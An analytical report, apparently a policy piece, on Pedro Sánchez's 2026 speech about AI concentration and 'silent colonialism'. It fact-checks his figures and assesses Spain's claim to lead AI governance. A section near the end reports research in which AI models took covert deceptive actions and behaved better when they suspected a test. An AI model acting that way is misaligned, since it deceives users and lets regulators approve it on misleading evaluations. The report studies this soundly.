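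The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recognised this danger in its preliminary report, which refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". The ministry could reduce the risk by downloading an open model, which the developer could not withdraw, but it would still need computers to run it. Even a domestic company's data centre may rely on Nvidia chips, cloud services from Microsoft or Amazon, and OpenAI's models, as McNeil (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. The cost of replacing each foreign part therefore matters more than who owns the building.

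In the second case, a company trains a model on a language community's writing without paying for it. Unlike land or copper, the text is still there afterwards, and the speakers may gain a useful translation tool. The panel was more worried about languages that AI leaves out. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Better models would need more Tigrinya text, so a simple ban on using it could leave speakers worse off.

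They could still object to having no say, because the company decides whether to include their language, sets the price of the product and keeps the profit. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, made this kind of complaint in 2023 about Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI had trained partly on Māori recordings from the internet. The example fits the theory of data colonialism better than it fits Sánchez's argument, which was about who controls the computers and the market rather than where the training data came from.

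Sánchez's comparison with colonialism is hardest to apply to Spain and the rest of the EU. They are rich, they elect their own governments, and they can fine foreign companies or keep products off the European market. Other countries also depend on their technology. The panel lists three companies that each have at least 80 per cent of the world market for one step in making advanced AI: Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in East Asia and ASML in Europe. ASML, which is Dutch, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. American AI companies need those chips, so Europe has leverage that colonies lacked.

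Spain's history makes the claim even more awkward. Spain ruled the Philippines, the home country of the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, for more than 300 years, and its empire also included Mexico and Chile, which each have a member on the panel. Sánchez did not mention this when he counted Europe among the victims of a new colonialism. His point about Europe's weakness was still reasonable. The EU can ban an unsafe American model, but the ban would not give European hospitals an equally good replacement.

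### Is dependence on suppliers colonial rule?

Countries depend on foreign suppliers for oil, medicines and aircraft, and few people would call that colonialism. The buyer signs a contract, gets something it wants and can regulate the seller. Calling this colonialism overstates how badly off the buyer is and plays down what people suffered under forced labour and foreign armies. The word may also suggest that the buyer needs independence, as colonies did, when it may only need more suppliers, some spare capacity and better contracts.

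Nkrumah observed that outsiders can direct a country's policy without governing it. AI may make this easier than other imports do. An airline keeps the aircraft it buys, but a company that offers a closed AI model runs it on its own computers and can change or withdraw it at any time. The model also answers people's questions about law, health and history, so its developer influences what they learn. The panel warned that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data can end up using AI with little "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit".

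This reply shows that dependence on AI can be unusually deep. It is most convincing for a country that cannot switch suppliers, enforce its own rules or build an alternative, where "neo-colonialism" might be a fair description. For Spain, "dependence" is more accurate, and Sánchez could have used that word without changing his argument. None of the argument's five steps relies on a comparison with colonial rule, so "colonialism" mainly added a moral accusation.

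### Dependence at the General Assembly and in the panel's report

Several governments raised similar concerns when the panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June. Costa Rica's representative said that Latin America and the Caribbean must not become "mere users, markets, data sources, or testing grounds" for other regions' technology, according to UN Transcripts. Uganda's representative did not want the Global South to be "a mere repository for raw data harvesting" and asked the panel to study ways of sharing the profits. Both complaints resemble criticisms of data colonialism, since they concern what companies take from a country as well as what they sell to it.

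Bangladesh and Russia were closer to Sánchez, but each took up only half of his argument. Bangladesh's representative asked how countries that use AI more than they develop it could prevent large technology companies from exploiting their dependence later. Russia's representative complained that infrastructure, technology and expertise were in the hands of "a small group of states", and did not mention companies. The difference affects the solution, because competition law might weaken a dominant company but would do little about a government that controls exports.

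None of these four speakers used the word "colonialism". Ressa didn't use it either, but she came close to the idea when she said that the Global South knew best what it meant to depend on systems "you did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control". She gave this experience as one reason the panel's independence had been contentious during the negotiations. The co-chairs did not directly answer Bangladesh's question about companies exploiting dependence.

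The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted a section to concentration in the report it published twelve days later, and it too avoided the word "colonialism" in its findings. The evidence supports much of the first step of Sánchez's argument. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, and the panel concluded that many decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new abilities therefore "sit inside private firms".

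Sánchez's second step looks weaker by this measure, which shows two large producers rather than the one he spoke of. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of those models (about 55 per cent), those in China 35 (about 33 per cent), and those in the rest of the world 13. The count gives minor and leading models equal weight, so it may understate the American lead.

Sánchez linked capacity to power in a single sentence. The panel members explained more fully how concentration could become power, describing separate mechanisms that economists can study. Dominant suppliers can charge high prices that even companies outside the AI industry have to pay. If AI replaces workers, income may move from wages in many countries to the owners of a few companies, and governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue. Large companies may also gain influence over the bodies meant to regulate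 them.

The report's solutions focus less on rules than Sánchez's did. The members discussed wider access to compute, regional development and investment in neglected languages, and thought that developing AI might now require coalitions of countries to pool their money, data and energy. This would give governments alternatives to the dominant suppliers, which common rules alone would not.

### Reactions and related criticism

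The Spanish government presented the speech mainly as a call for cooperation. La Moncloa headlined its English account with "common rules for all" rather than the charge of colonialism. Sánchez kept to the theme of oligarchy in his later campaign against "tecno-oligarcas".

Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher on the panel, assigned blame in much the same way in an interview with the Spanish news site elDiario.es. He said people must regain control from the "tech bros" rather than from AI, according to *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* (del Castillo, 2026). The blog post *¿Qué debemos hacer con la IA?* (Alvy, 2026) repeated the line two days later and attributed it to him. He was criticising a group of people, without the national element in Sánchez's speech. The panel's report differs in emphasis, warning at length that people could lose control of AI systems themselves. Both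 dangers may be real, and companies that race each other to release autonomous systems could make both worse.

UN officials used similar language during the rest of 2026. At the launch of the panel's report in July, Guterres said that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome, UN News reported. In September the Mexican magazine Expansión headlined an article with a UN warning about the nearly unlimited power of "a handful of men" (Ramírez, 2026, *Un puñado de hombres tiene un poder casi ilimitado*). By November Guterres was warning that AI would shift power, and he wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause, according to Servindi's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio de poder* (2026). Sánchez did not necessarily influence them, since the UN's own advisory body had made a similar complaint in 2024.

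Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, made a more radical criticism, though of the panel's report rather than the speech. He argued that the UN condemns concentration while promoting the rapid spread of AI, which brings the dominant companies more customers and investment in their infrastructure. Even the Global Fund on AI that Guterres proposed could deepen dependence if those companies contributed the compute and the models.

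The same criticism applies to Sánchez. Common rules could require companies to test their systems or protect users' data, but the companies would still own the computers. Rules could reduce their power in some ways, though, such as by making it easier for customers to move their data and software to a competitor. McNeil faulted the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over compute, data and talent. That part of the criticism is unfair to the panel, because Resolution 79/325 does not allow it to recommend policies. Sánchez was free to propose such reforms but did not.

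## Checking the figures and examples in the speech

Sánchez cited seven figures to support his charge of silent colonialism. He credited the EU's share of compute to an earlier speaker and named no source for the others. The figures on compute and investment match published data. The figure in his comparison with Spain's economy is slightly too high, and the source of his market share figure is unclear. His example from nuclear arms control contains a mistake, and his example from AI research leaves out details that change its meaning.

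### The market share of five companies

Sánchez said that five companies, all from the same country, had almost 60 per cent of the market for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code and other content). He did not name them. Two market research firms list the same five leaders, all American: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. MarketsandMarkets' *Top Generative AI Companies* puts their combined share at around 45 to 50 per cent, but Global Market Insights' *Generative AI Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) puts it at 71 per cent.

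Estimates like these depend on what analysts include in the market. Global Market Insights includes services such as adapting models for business customers, and estimates $53.7 billion for 2025. S&P Global (2025) includes only packaged software with generative AI at its core, and estimates $16 billion for 2024. Global Market Insights dates its 71 per cent figure to 2025 in one passage and to 2024 in another. It published this edition five months after the speech, so Sánchez can't have used it.

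S&P Global explains its method best. Its analysts modelled the revenue of 450 companies and found that the largest eight had 63 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2025. The largest five must therefore have had between 39 per cent (their share if all eight were the same size) and 63 per cent. "Almost 60 per cent" is possible, but near the top of that range.

S&P Global nevertheless called the market competitive. It used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and moderate concentration starts at 1,500. Generative AI scored 857, so no single company had more than about 29 per cent.

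The index treats each company as independent, so the low score suggests that customers can choose between suppliers. But a single government could cut off all foreign customers of the five companies. If they were counted as one supplier for that reason, the index would rise to roughly 3,600, well above the 2,500 threshold for high concentration.

Concentration is much higher among start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic earned about 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups tracked by the news site The Information, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. That figure excludes Google and Microsoft, so it can't confirm or replace the one in the speech.

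### Where the compute figures come from

Sánchez's compute figures, 74 per cent for the United States and 5 per cent for the EU, are easier to trace. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), a note published by the US Federal Reserve, put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent, China's at 14 per cent and the EU's at 4.8 per cent. Haag used data up to July 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI.

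Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* describes how its researchers look for clusters, large groups of AI chips that work together, in news articles, press releases, web searches and companies' reports on how they trained their models. For each cluster, they record the location, the owner and how sure they are that it exists. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) analysed 500 of these clusters and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. The UN panel's preliminary report gives the same two percentages, almost certainly from the same research, so it does not independently confirm the figures in the speech.

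The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity, according to Haag. The United States has 74 per cent of the capacity that researchers have found, but its share of the rest is unknown. If the data cover 20 per cent of the world's capacity and the United States has 60 per cent of the rest, its true share would be 0.2 × 74 + 0.8 × 60, or about 63 per cent. That would still be a large lead, but a smaller one than Sánchez described.

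China's share is particularly uncertain. Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese clusters from its public data and rounds their values to one significant figure. Haag called indicators of Chinese compute unreliable and warned that smuggled chips could make the true total higher. But Chinese media reported in March 2025 that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing resources were idle. Analysts who start from the same research can also get different ratios. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* reports that the United States has nine times China's capacity, while Haag's percentages imply about five times.

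The country shares are also based on where a cluster is, not who owns it. If Microsoft builds a cluster in Spain, it counts towards the EU's 5 per cent even though an American company controls it. Ownership would be a better measure for an argument about the power of companies, and would probably make Europe look weaker. Sánchez could also have cited Epoch AI's finding, from the same research, that companies' share of the recorded compute rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of countries for his claim that governments have lost ground to business.

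The data were about nine months old by the time of the speech. The performance of AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months, so if total capacity grew at a similar rate, about half of the capacity that existed in April 2026 was too new to be in the data. Epoch AI still dates its country comparison to May 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) was using that comparison in June 2026.

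More recent spending does not suggest that the American lead has collapsed. The Carnegie Endowment expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, while companies and governments worldwide would spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned about the power of large technology companies, which Euronews' *El jefe de DD.HH. de la ONU alerta del oligopolio de la IA* (2026) described as an oligopoly. Diario Panorama's *La ONU lanzó una dura advertencia sobre la IA* (2026) reported that five companies held more than 70 per cent of AI's computing capacity. Sánchez counted by country, but a count by company fits his argument better.

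### What the investment figures leave out

Sánchez's investment figures match Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics. It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.88 billion in the United States, $20.92 billion in Europe and $12.41 billion in China. The American total is 13.7 times Europe's and 23.0 times China's, which round to his figures of 14 and 23.

Stanford took the numbers from Quid, a company with a database of AI deals. The numbers cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings are in separate categories. The figure also leaves out what established companies such as Google spend on data centres from their own revenue.

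Sánchez said that the American private sector had invested the $286 billion. The figure is what AI companies in the United States received, including some money from abroad. The Japanese company SoftBank led the funding round in which OpenAI raised $40 billion. That round equalled 14 per cent of the American total and was almost twice what AI companies in all of Europe received that year.

A few such deals can change the totals, so the ratios vary a great deal from year to year. American investment grew by 160 per cent in 2025, while China's grew by 32 per cent and Europe's by 7 per cent. These growth rates imply that the United States had about 12 times China's investment in 2024 and less than 6 times Europe's. Sánchez had the latest figures, but they were for 2025, when the gap suddenly doubled.

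The comparison with China has a bigger problem, because it leaves out state investment. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025, against $757.3 billion in the United States. The American private total is 5.7 times China's, but only about 2.4 times China's if the state funds are added. That is far below 23, though the calculation is rough because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both Chinese totals.

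American and European public spending would make much less difference. The United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, and European governments committed about $3.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI.

Sánchez's figure for Europe probably overstates the EU's total. Stanford's European total appears to include the United Kingdom, which received $5.9 billion. If the United Kingdom were excluded, the American total would be at least 19 times the European one. Spain is not on Stanford's list of the 15 countries that received the most. Sweden, last on that list, received $0.97 billion. Spain had 33 newly funded AI companies in 2025, compared with 1,953 in the United States.

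### The comparison with Spain's GDP

Sánchez said that American investment was equal to 17 per cent of Spain's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year. Spain's statistics office put GDP for 2025 at €1,687.152 billion in INE's *Quarterly National Spanish Accounts* (2026). The average exchange rate that year was $1.13 to the euro, according to the Bank of Finland's *Average annual exchange rates for the year 2025*. The calculation has two steps:

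1. $285.88 billion ÷ 1.13 = €253.0 billion
2. €253.0 billion ÷ €1,687.152 billion = 15.0 per cent

The correct figure is therefore 15 per cent. The simplest explanation for the error is that somebody forgot to convert the currency, because dividing 285.88 by 1,687.152 gives 16.9 per cent.

Alternatively, the speechwriters may have used Spain's GDP for 2024, which was €1,594.33 billion according to IGAE, the Spanish government's accounting office. At the average 2024 rate of $1.082 in FRED's *U.S. Dollars to Euro Spot Exchange Rate*, the American investment was 16.6 per cent of that, which also rounds to 17. The mistake adds about €34 billion to the comparison but doesn't affect the argument, since 15 per cent of a large European economy is still a striking amount.

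### Was spending on AI safety "minuscule"?

Sánchez gave no figure for the spending he called "minuscule". He described its purpose as "seguridad", which can mean "safety" or "security", and the government's English translation uses "security".

Stanford's investment data can't settle this, because they show how much money companies raised, not how they spent it. The large AI companies do not appear to publish comparable accounts of their safety spending. It would also be hard to agree on what to count. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon is safety work, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell, so one company could count the whole cost of that training and another none of it.

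Some evidence suggests that safety teams struggle for resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. This evidence covers one team at one company, so it does not provide a total for the industry.

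Sánchez may well be right in relative terms, even though one per cent of $286 billion is $2.86 billion, which would pay for a great deal of research. But he was guessing. A government that wanted the actual figure could require companies to report their spending under a common definition.

### The nuclear treaty

Sánchez used nuclear energy as an example of a dangerous technology that governments and scientists had limited. He then said, in the government's unofficial English translation, that the "nuclear non-proliferation treaty has now expired". The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has not expired. It entered into force in 1970, its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and they were due to begin a review conference in New York five days after the speech.

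Sánchez almost certainly meant New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and expired on 5 February 2026, eleven weeks before the Madrid meeting. He called on "those nuclear powers" to negotiate a new treaty, which fits an agreement between two countries better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has joined. In Spanish he said "se ha superado", which is closer to "has been overtaken by events" than to "has expired". The translators made the error more definite, but Sánchez himself called it a non-proliferation treaty.

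New START limited the arsenals of two countries that already had nuclear weapons, while the non-proliferation treaty is meant to stop more countries from getting them. The non-proliferation treaty would have been a better example for Sánchez. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. New START is a less encouraging precedent for AI because it shows that an agreement between rivals can end when they stop cooperating.

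Sánchez also made a smaller mistake when he said that the General Assembly created the panel in 2024. It did so in 2025.

### The "watchers" study

At the end of the speech, Sánchez described a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception. He said the models had called the humans who monitor them "watchers" and had acted differently when they knew they were being observed.

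The two organisations published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. The researchers tested whether training could reduce covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider rules against deception before acting, then put the models in situations where they could deceive. In o3, covert actions fell from about 13 per cent of cases to less than 1 per cent.

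But some of that improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. These models write out their reasoning before answering, and they sometimes wrote that a situation looked like an evaluation. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited this reasoning to say that the situation was a test, and more when the researchers edited it to say that it was not. Sánchez was therefore broadly right that the models' behaviour changed, although the study examined whether they suspected a test, not whether a person was watching.

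The word "watchers" does appear in the published excerpts, along with other strange uses of English, such as "disclaim" and "overshadow". The researchers found some of this language hard to interpret. In places "watchers" seems to refer to human overseers, but the word alone doesn't show that a model resents them or plans to escape them. The study also doesn't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to bring out bad behaviour. Sánchez went well beyond these results when he said that AI "decides for itself when to follow the rules".

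Later work supports the underlying concern. When Anthropic tested its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, also in September 2025, its researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A regulator that relies on pre-release tests could therefore approve a model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

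### Verdicts and their effect on the argument

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies have almost 60 per cent of the generative AI market | Not identified | Plausible but unconfirmed; other estimates for a leading five range from 45 to 71 per cent |
| The United States has 74 per cent of compute and the EU 5 per cent | Haag, using Epoch AI's data | Accurate for known clusters, which are 10 to 20 per cent of the total |
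| American private investment was $286 billion in 2025 | Stanford HAI | Correct, as money that AI companies in the United States received |
| This was 14 times Europe's and 23 times China's | Stanford HAI | Correct for private money, but misleading about China |
| It equalled 17 per cent of Spain's GDP | INE for GDP | Too high; the figure is 15 per cent |
| Spending on AI safety was "minuscule" | None given | Possible but unproven |
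| The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has expired | None given | Wrong; he probably meant New START |
| Models call their human monitors "watchers" | Apollo Research and OpenAI | The word occurs, but its meaning is not always clear |
| Models act differently when observed | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Broadly right for suspected tests |

Most of the corrections do not affect the speech's argument, which does not depend on Spain's GDP or on a nuclear treaty. The United States would still be far ahead in compute if its true share were 63 per cent instead of 74. The missing evidence for the claim about safety spending matters more, because Sánchez used that claim to support the charge that the companies serve only their own interests.

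The most serious omission is China. Sánchez left out Chinese state funds, which made AI look more like one country's property than it is.

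## Spain's claim to lead international AI governance

For most of 2026 the Spanish government described Spain as a leader in governing AI. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El español Román Orús, designado por Naciones Unidas miembro del Panel Científico* (2026) presents Orús's appointment to the panel as a sign that Spain is consolidating its "leadership" in the field. In April the digital minister, Óscar López, called that leadership "recognised in all international reports", according to La Moncloa's *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026). A month after the panel met in Madrid, the government presented a bill with slides headed "España líder en IA" and listed the meeting among its achievements (La Moncloa, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, 2026).

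A country can lead by bringing other governments together, writing rules, supplying expertise or building the technology, and it can do one of these without the others. Switzerland has hosted arms talks for decades without being a military power, and a country could build the world's best AI models while refusing to discuss them with anyone.

Spain's record also depends heavily on one government, which is about to leave office. Sánchez lost the general election of 29 November 2026. The conservative Popular Party and the far-right Vox together won a majority, and Sánchez remains only as interim prime minister until they form a government (ABC News, *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Sánchez*, 2026).

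### Bringing governments together

The best evidence for Spain's claim is its work on Resolution 79/325, though half the credit belongs to Costa Rica, its co-facilitator. Other governments evidently trusted the two countries' ambassadors to run the negotiation. That doesn't mean they share Spain's views on AI, because a co-facilitator has to look for wording everyone can accept.

Spain then sought a role in the panel itself. The Diplomat in Spain's *Spain will host the next “In Defense of Democracy” summit in 2026* describes its September 2025 offer only as one "to participate" in the panel. Sánchez was more specific at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, a week after the General Assembly appointed the members, saying that Spain was "eager to host a meeting of this panel in the coming months" (González, 2026, *Sánchez calls in New Delhi for “an inclusive global framework*).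 The members met in Madrid nine weeks later. Earlier in February, Spain had hosted an international summit in A Coruña on the responsible military use of AI, a subject the panel may not cover.

Spain has been less able to bring in the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and voted against the panel's members. Sánchez was one of President Trump's loudest critics in Europe, and the two clashed over Iran, Venezuela and NATO spending, as ABC News notes. Probably no host could have changed American policy towards the UN, but Spain's open quarrels with Washington leave it badly placed to mediate between the United States and other countries.

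### The UN lab in Valencia

The most lasting result of Spain's diplomacy is a small UN office, the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, in Quart de Poblet, just outside Valencia. Spain and the UN signed the agreement for it in May 2025. The lab is part of ODET, the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat.

Spain funds the lab with a voluntary contribution of €3 million. At the signing, Amandeep Singh Gill, head of ODET, thanked Spain for its "firm commitment", according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025). The ministry later mentioned a two-year period. If the money must cover both years, the lab has about €1.5 million a year, enough for a modest team and some workshops.

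In February 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital said this money financed the lab. In May, La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026) presented it as support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. The amount and the year are the same, so this is almost certainly one contribution and should not count twice in Spain's favour. If most of it went to Valencia, it probably didn't pay for the Madrid meeting.

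The government's explanation for choosing Valencia also changed. In 2025 it linked the office to the region's recovery from the October 2024 floods (La Moncloa, 2025). A year later it attributed the choice, "among other reasons", to Spain's leading role in AI governance at the UN. Both explanations may be true, but the earlier one suggests that regional policy influenced the choice.

The AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia compares how countries govern AI, builds networks of experts and tries out new ways for governments to cooperate. It officially opened on 28 May 2026 with four workshops over two days, attended by about 60 people. UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) describes two lines of work. One is interoperability, or making different countries' rules work together so that, for example, a company could use the same safety test to satisfy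 two regulators. The other is how companies apply governance rules in practice.

Each was to produce a paper for the Geneva Dialogue in July. The paper on interoperability was to map existing rules and give governments policy options, which the panel's mandate did not allow. Both papers would express the contributing experts' views and not necessarily the UN's. The lab's Spanish director, Ana García Robles, previously ran a European association for the data industry. She warned in April that including the Global South could be "formal, but not substantive" if its countries were heard but could not shape the discussion.

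Six months after opening, the lab has a director, premises and a programme, but its value to other governments is harder to establish. Spain hoped it would become an "indispensable producer of knowledge", which it can only be if governments use its work.

### Writing the rules

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, in the second half of 2023. Its achievement in that role was reaching a deal on the EU's AI Act. Spain had to negotiate with the European Parliament on behalf of governments that disagreed among themselves. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate their own general-purpose models through codes of conduct, while Parliament wanted binding duties. The Council and Parliament also argued over police use of facial recognition. They reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, three weeks before Spain's presidency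 ended.

*Atlas de la IA en España* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026), the government's own stocktake, goes further and lists the "approval" of the AI Act during the Spanish presidency. Parliament and the Council formally approved the Act in the first half of 2024, when Belgium held the presidency. The European Commission wrote the original proposal in 2021, and Spain's role was to broker the final compromise, which was difficult and important.

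In 2026 Spain pressed for changes to the same law. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, Spain led the effort to ban two more kinds of AI system: those that make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and those that can generate child sexual abuse material. López defended the first ban with the example of a 13-year-old girl "being undressed by Grok", the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. If other governments adopted the bans because Spain asked, this is better evidence of leadership than the presidency, because nobody assigned Spain the task, but so far the account of Spain's role comes from Spain itself.

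In August 2023, before the EU had agreed on the AI Act, Spain adopted the statute of a national supervisory agency, AESIA (BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023)). The agency, which the government calls the first of its kind in Europe, started work in June 2024. Spain also ran the EU's first regulatory sandbox for AI, in which 12 companies each tested one system against the coming rules under official supervision. The government used the lessons to write 16 guides for other businesses.

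AESIA is attached to the digital ministry, which also promotes AI and invests in AI companies. This arrangement makes coordination easier, but the agency could have to penalise a company in which the state holds shares.

The agency's larger problem is that parliament has not passed the law meant to support it. The EU's rules apply directly in Spain, but each country has to set its own penalties within EU limits and decide which authority enforces what. Spain's bill was to do this. The history of the bill is short:

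| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The cabinet approves a first draft, to be handled as urgent |
| August 2025 | EU countries can start fining companies for banned AI practices |
| 26 May 2026 | The cabinet approves the final bill |
| 30 June 2026 | The deadline for amendments in Congress |
| Early October 2026 | Parliament dissolves and pending bills lapse |

Spain's AI bill began under an urgent procedure (ESMARTCITY, 2025) but took more than 14 months to get from the first draft to the final bill. It would have given every ministry an AI officer, created an inventory of risky systems in the central administration, and regulated some uses of biometric identification. The draft also let the authorities temporarily withdraw a system from the Spanish market after a serious incident, such as a death (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025).

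The Congreso de los Diputados sent the AI bill to its economy committee (*Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026), but it had not become law by August. When parliament dissolved, 89 government bills and 220 other legislative proposals lapsed, according to *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen con el fin* (2026) by Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation. The AI bill was almost certainly among them, as was a bill to keep children under 16 off social media. The next parliament can debate them only if somebody introduces them again.

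Sánchez led a minority government. *I have a plan, but they won't let me apply it* (López Plana, 2026) described the government's yearly plan for new laws as a manual of "political survival" in a fragmented parliament. The lack of a majority explains part of the difficulty, but parliament had the AI bill for only about four months. Most of the delay came earlier, while the government was still consulting on its own text. Other EU countries also fell behind, but few of them were calling themselves leaders in AI governance.

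### Supplying expertise

Orús is a research professor in San Sebastián and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, which compresses AI models to reduce the computing power they need. His place on the panel is a credit to his work, but it is weaker evidence of Spanish leadership, because 36 other countries also have a member. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital presented the appointment as a sign of Spanish leadership, and acknowledged in the same note that members are independent of governments. The Spanish state is also an investor in Multiverse, which the ministry's *Atlas* lists among companies partly owned by the public sector.

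Carme Artigas had more influence on the panel's design, because she and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the UN advisory body that proposed it. For about two months after that body started work in October 2023, Artigas was also Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI and led the EU Council's negotiations on the AI Act.

She left the government at the end of 2023, nine months before the advisory body published its report. IE Law School (2024) still used her old title when it described her presentation of the report in Madrid in October 2024. Like Orús, she advised the UN as an individual, but her case better supports the government's claim because she gained much of her experience of AI regulation in public office.

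Spain's International AI Advisory Council brings foreign expertise to the Spanish government. The digital ministry set it up in 2024 under the sociologist Manuel Castells, a former minister in Sánchez's government. La Moncloa's *Meeting of the International Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* lists 11 members, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Carissa Véliz. They met in Madrid in June 2024 to discuss data, jobs and political polarisation, and also met Sánchez.

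In October 2026, in the run-up to the election, the council backed AI regulation. Público's *Expertos internacionales respaldan la regulación de la IA frente a los tecno-oligarcas* (2026) presented this as support against the "tecno-oligarcas". The ministry chose the council's members, so their support is not an independent assessment of its policy. But the ministry's original list included a Google manager and a Microsoft researcher, so it had not picked only people from outside the industry.

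### Building the technology

Sánchez's government was building a good deal of AI, although he said in Madrid that Spain did not want to join the AI race. Its main project is ALIA, a family of open models trained in Spanish, with at least a fifth of the training in the country's other official languages. Town councils, the tax agency and the Alhambra have started using it. Barcelona and Galicia have two of the first "AI factories", EU-backed centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. The government also put more than €1.5 billion into deploying AI.

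These projects are consistent with staying out of the race if the race means competing to build the most powerful model. A town council doesn't need such a model to answer letters in Galician. Sánchez told the New Delhi summit that the aim was "technological sovereignty", which fits his complaint in Madrid about "silent colonialism".

Spain's bid for an AI gigafactory is harder to reconcile with what he said. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital wants the gigafactory to train "new-generation models", with public and private investment that could exceed €4 billion. Even that would be less than 1 per cent of what the largest American technology companies are expected to spend on computing in 2026 alone, so Spain could hardly win the race with it. Spain may instead have wanted enough capacity to be less dependent, and presented a limit on its means as a choice.

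The ministry supports its claim to leadership with a list of rankings, including these:

| Measure | Spain's position |
|---|---|
| Stanford's overall AI ranking | 7th in the world |
| Use of generative AI by people of working age | 6th in the world, at 44.2 per cent |
| Public AI contracts, 2013–2024 | 3rd in the world, with 187 |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 2016–2024 | 1st in the world |
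| Private investment in AI start-ups since 2020 | 5th in the EU |

These are good results for a country of Spain's size, and López had some reason to be proud of them. But most measure how much people use, buy or talk about AI, and none measures influence on other governments. Spain ranked first for mentions of AI in legislative proceedings but still hasn't passed its main AI law.

### From New Delhi to New York

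Sánchez's speeches became more combative over the year. His speech in New Delhi was mostly an argument for cooperation, though he listed dangers including the "extreme concentration of power", malicious use, loss of human control, environmental damage and mass job losses. He thought existing safeguards fell short and proposed that governments regulate AI at home, as Spain had with its supervisory agency, and agree on a global framework through the UN. He congratulated the UN on the panel.

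By the time of the Madrid meeting, he was accusing companies from one country of colonialism. At the launch of the Valencia lab in May, López spoke of "the rise of techno-fascism". In September Sánchez made the "tecno-oligarcas", the owners of the largest technology companies, his main target.

On 21 September Sánchez presented a plan called IA360, which La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360 y promueve un acuerdo de país* (2026) describes as a road map for the next 12 months. The plan combined more supervision of AI with changes to education and help for small businesses, according to Euronews' *Sánchez planta cara a los "tecno-oligarcas" con un plan* (2026). He also promised to call unions and employers together for a national agreement on AI (Europa Press' *Sánchez presenta el 'Plan IA360' y convocará a los agentes sociales* (2026)).

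The largest sum announced that day was €600 million in vouchers to help small firms and self-employed people adopt AI, as Europa Press' *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones para que pymes y autónomos* (2026) reported. This was 200 times Spain's contribution to the Valencia lab. The scheme also fits poorly with Sánchez's attack on the tecno-oligarcas, because many of the AI tools a small firm can buy run on American models or cloud services. Unless the scheme favoured European products, some of the public money would have gone to the companies he was criticising.

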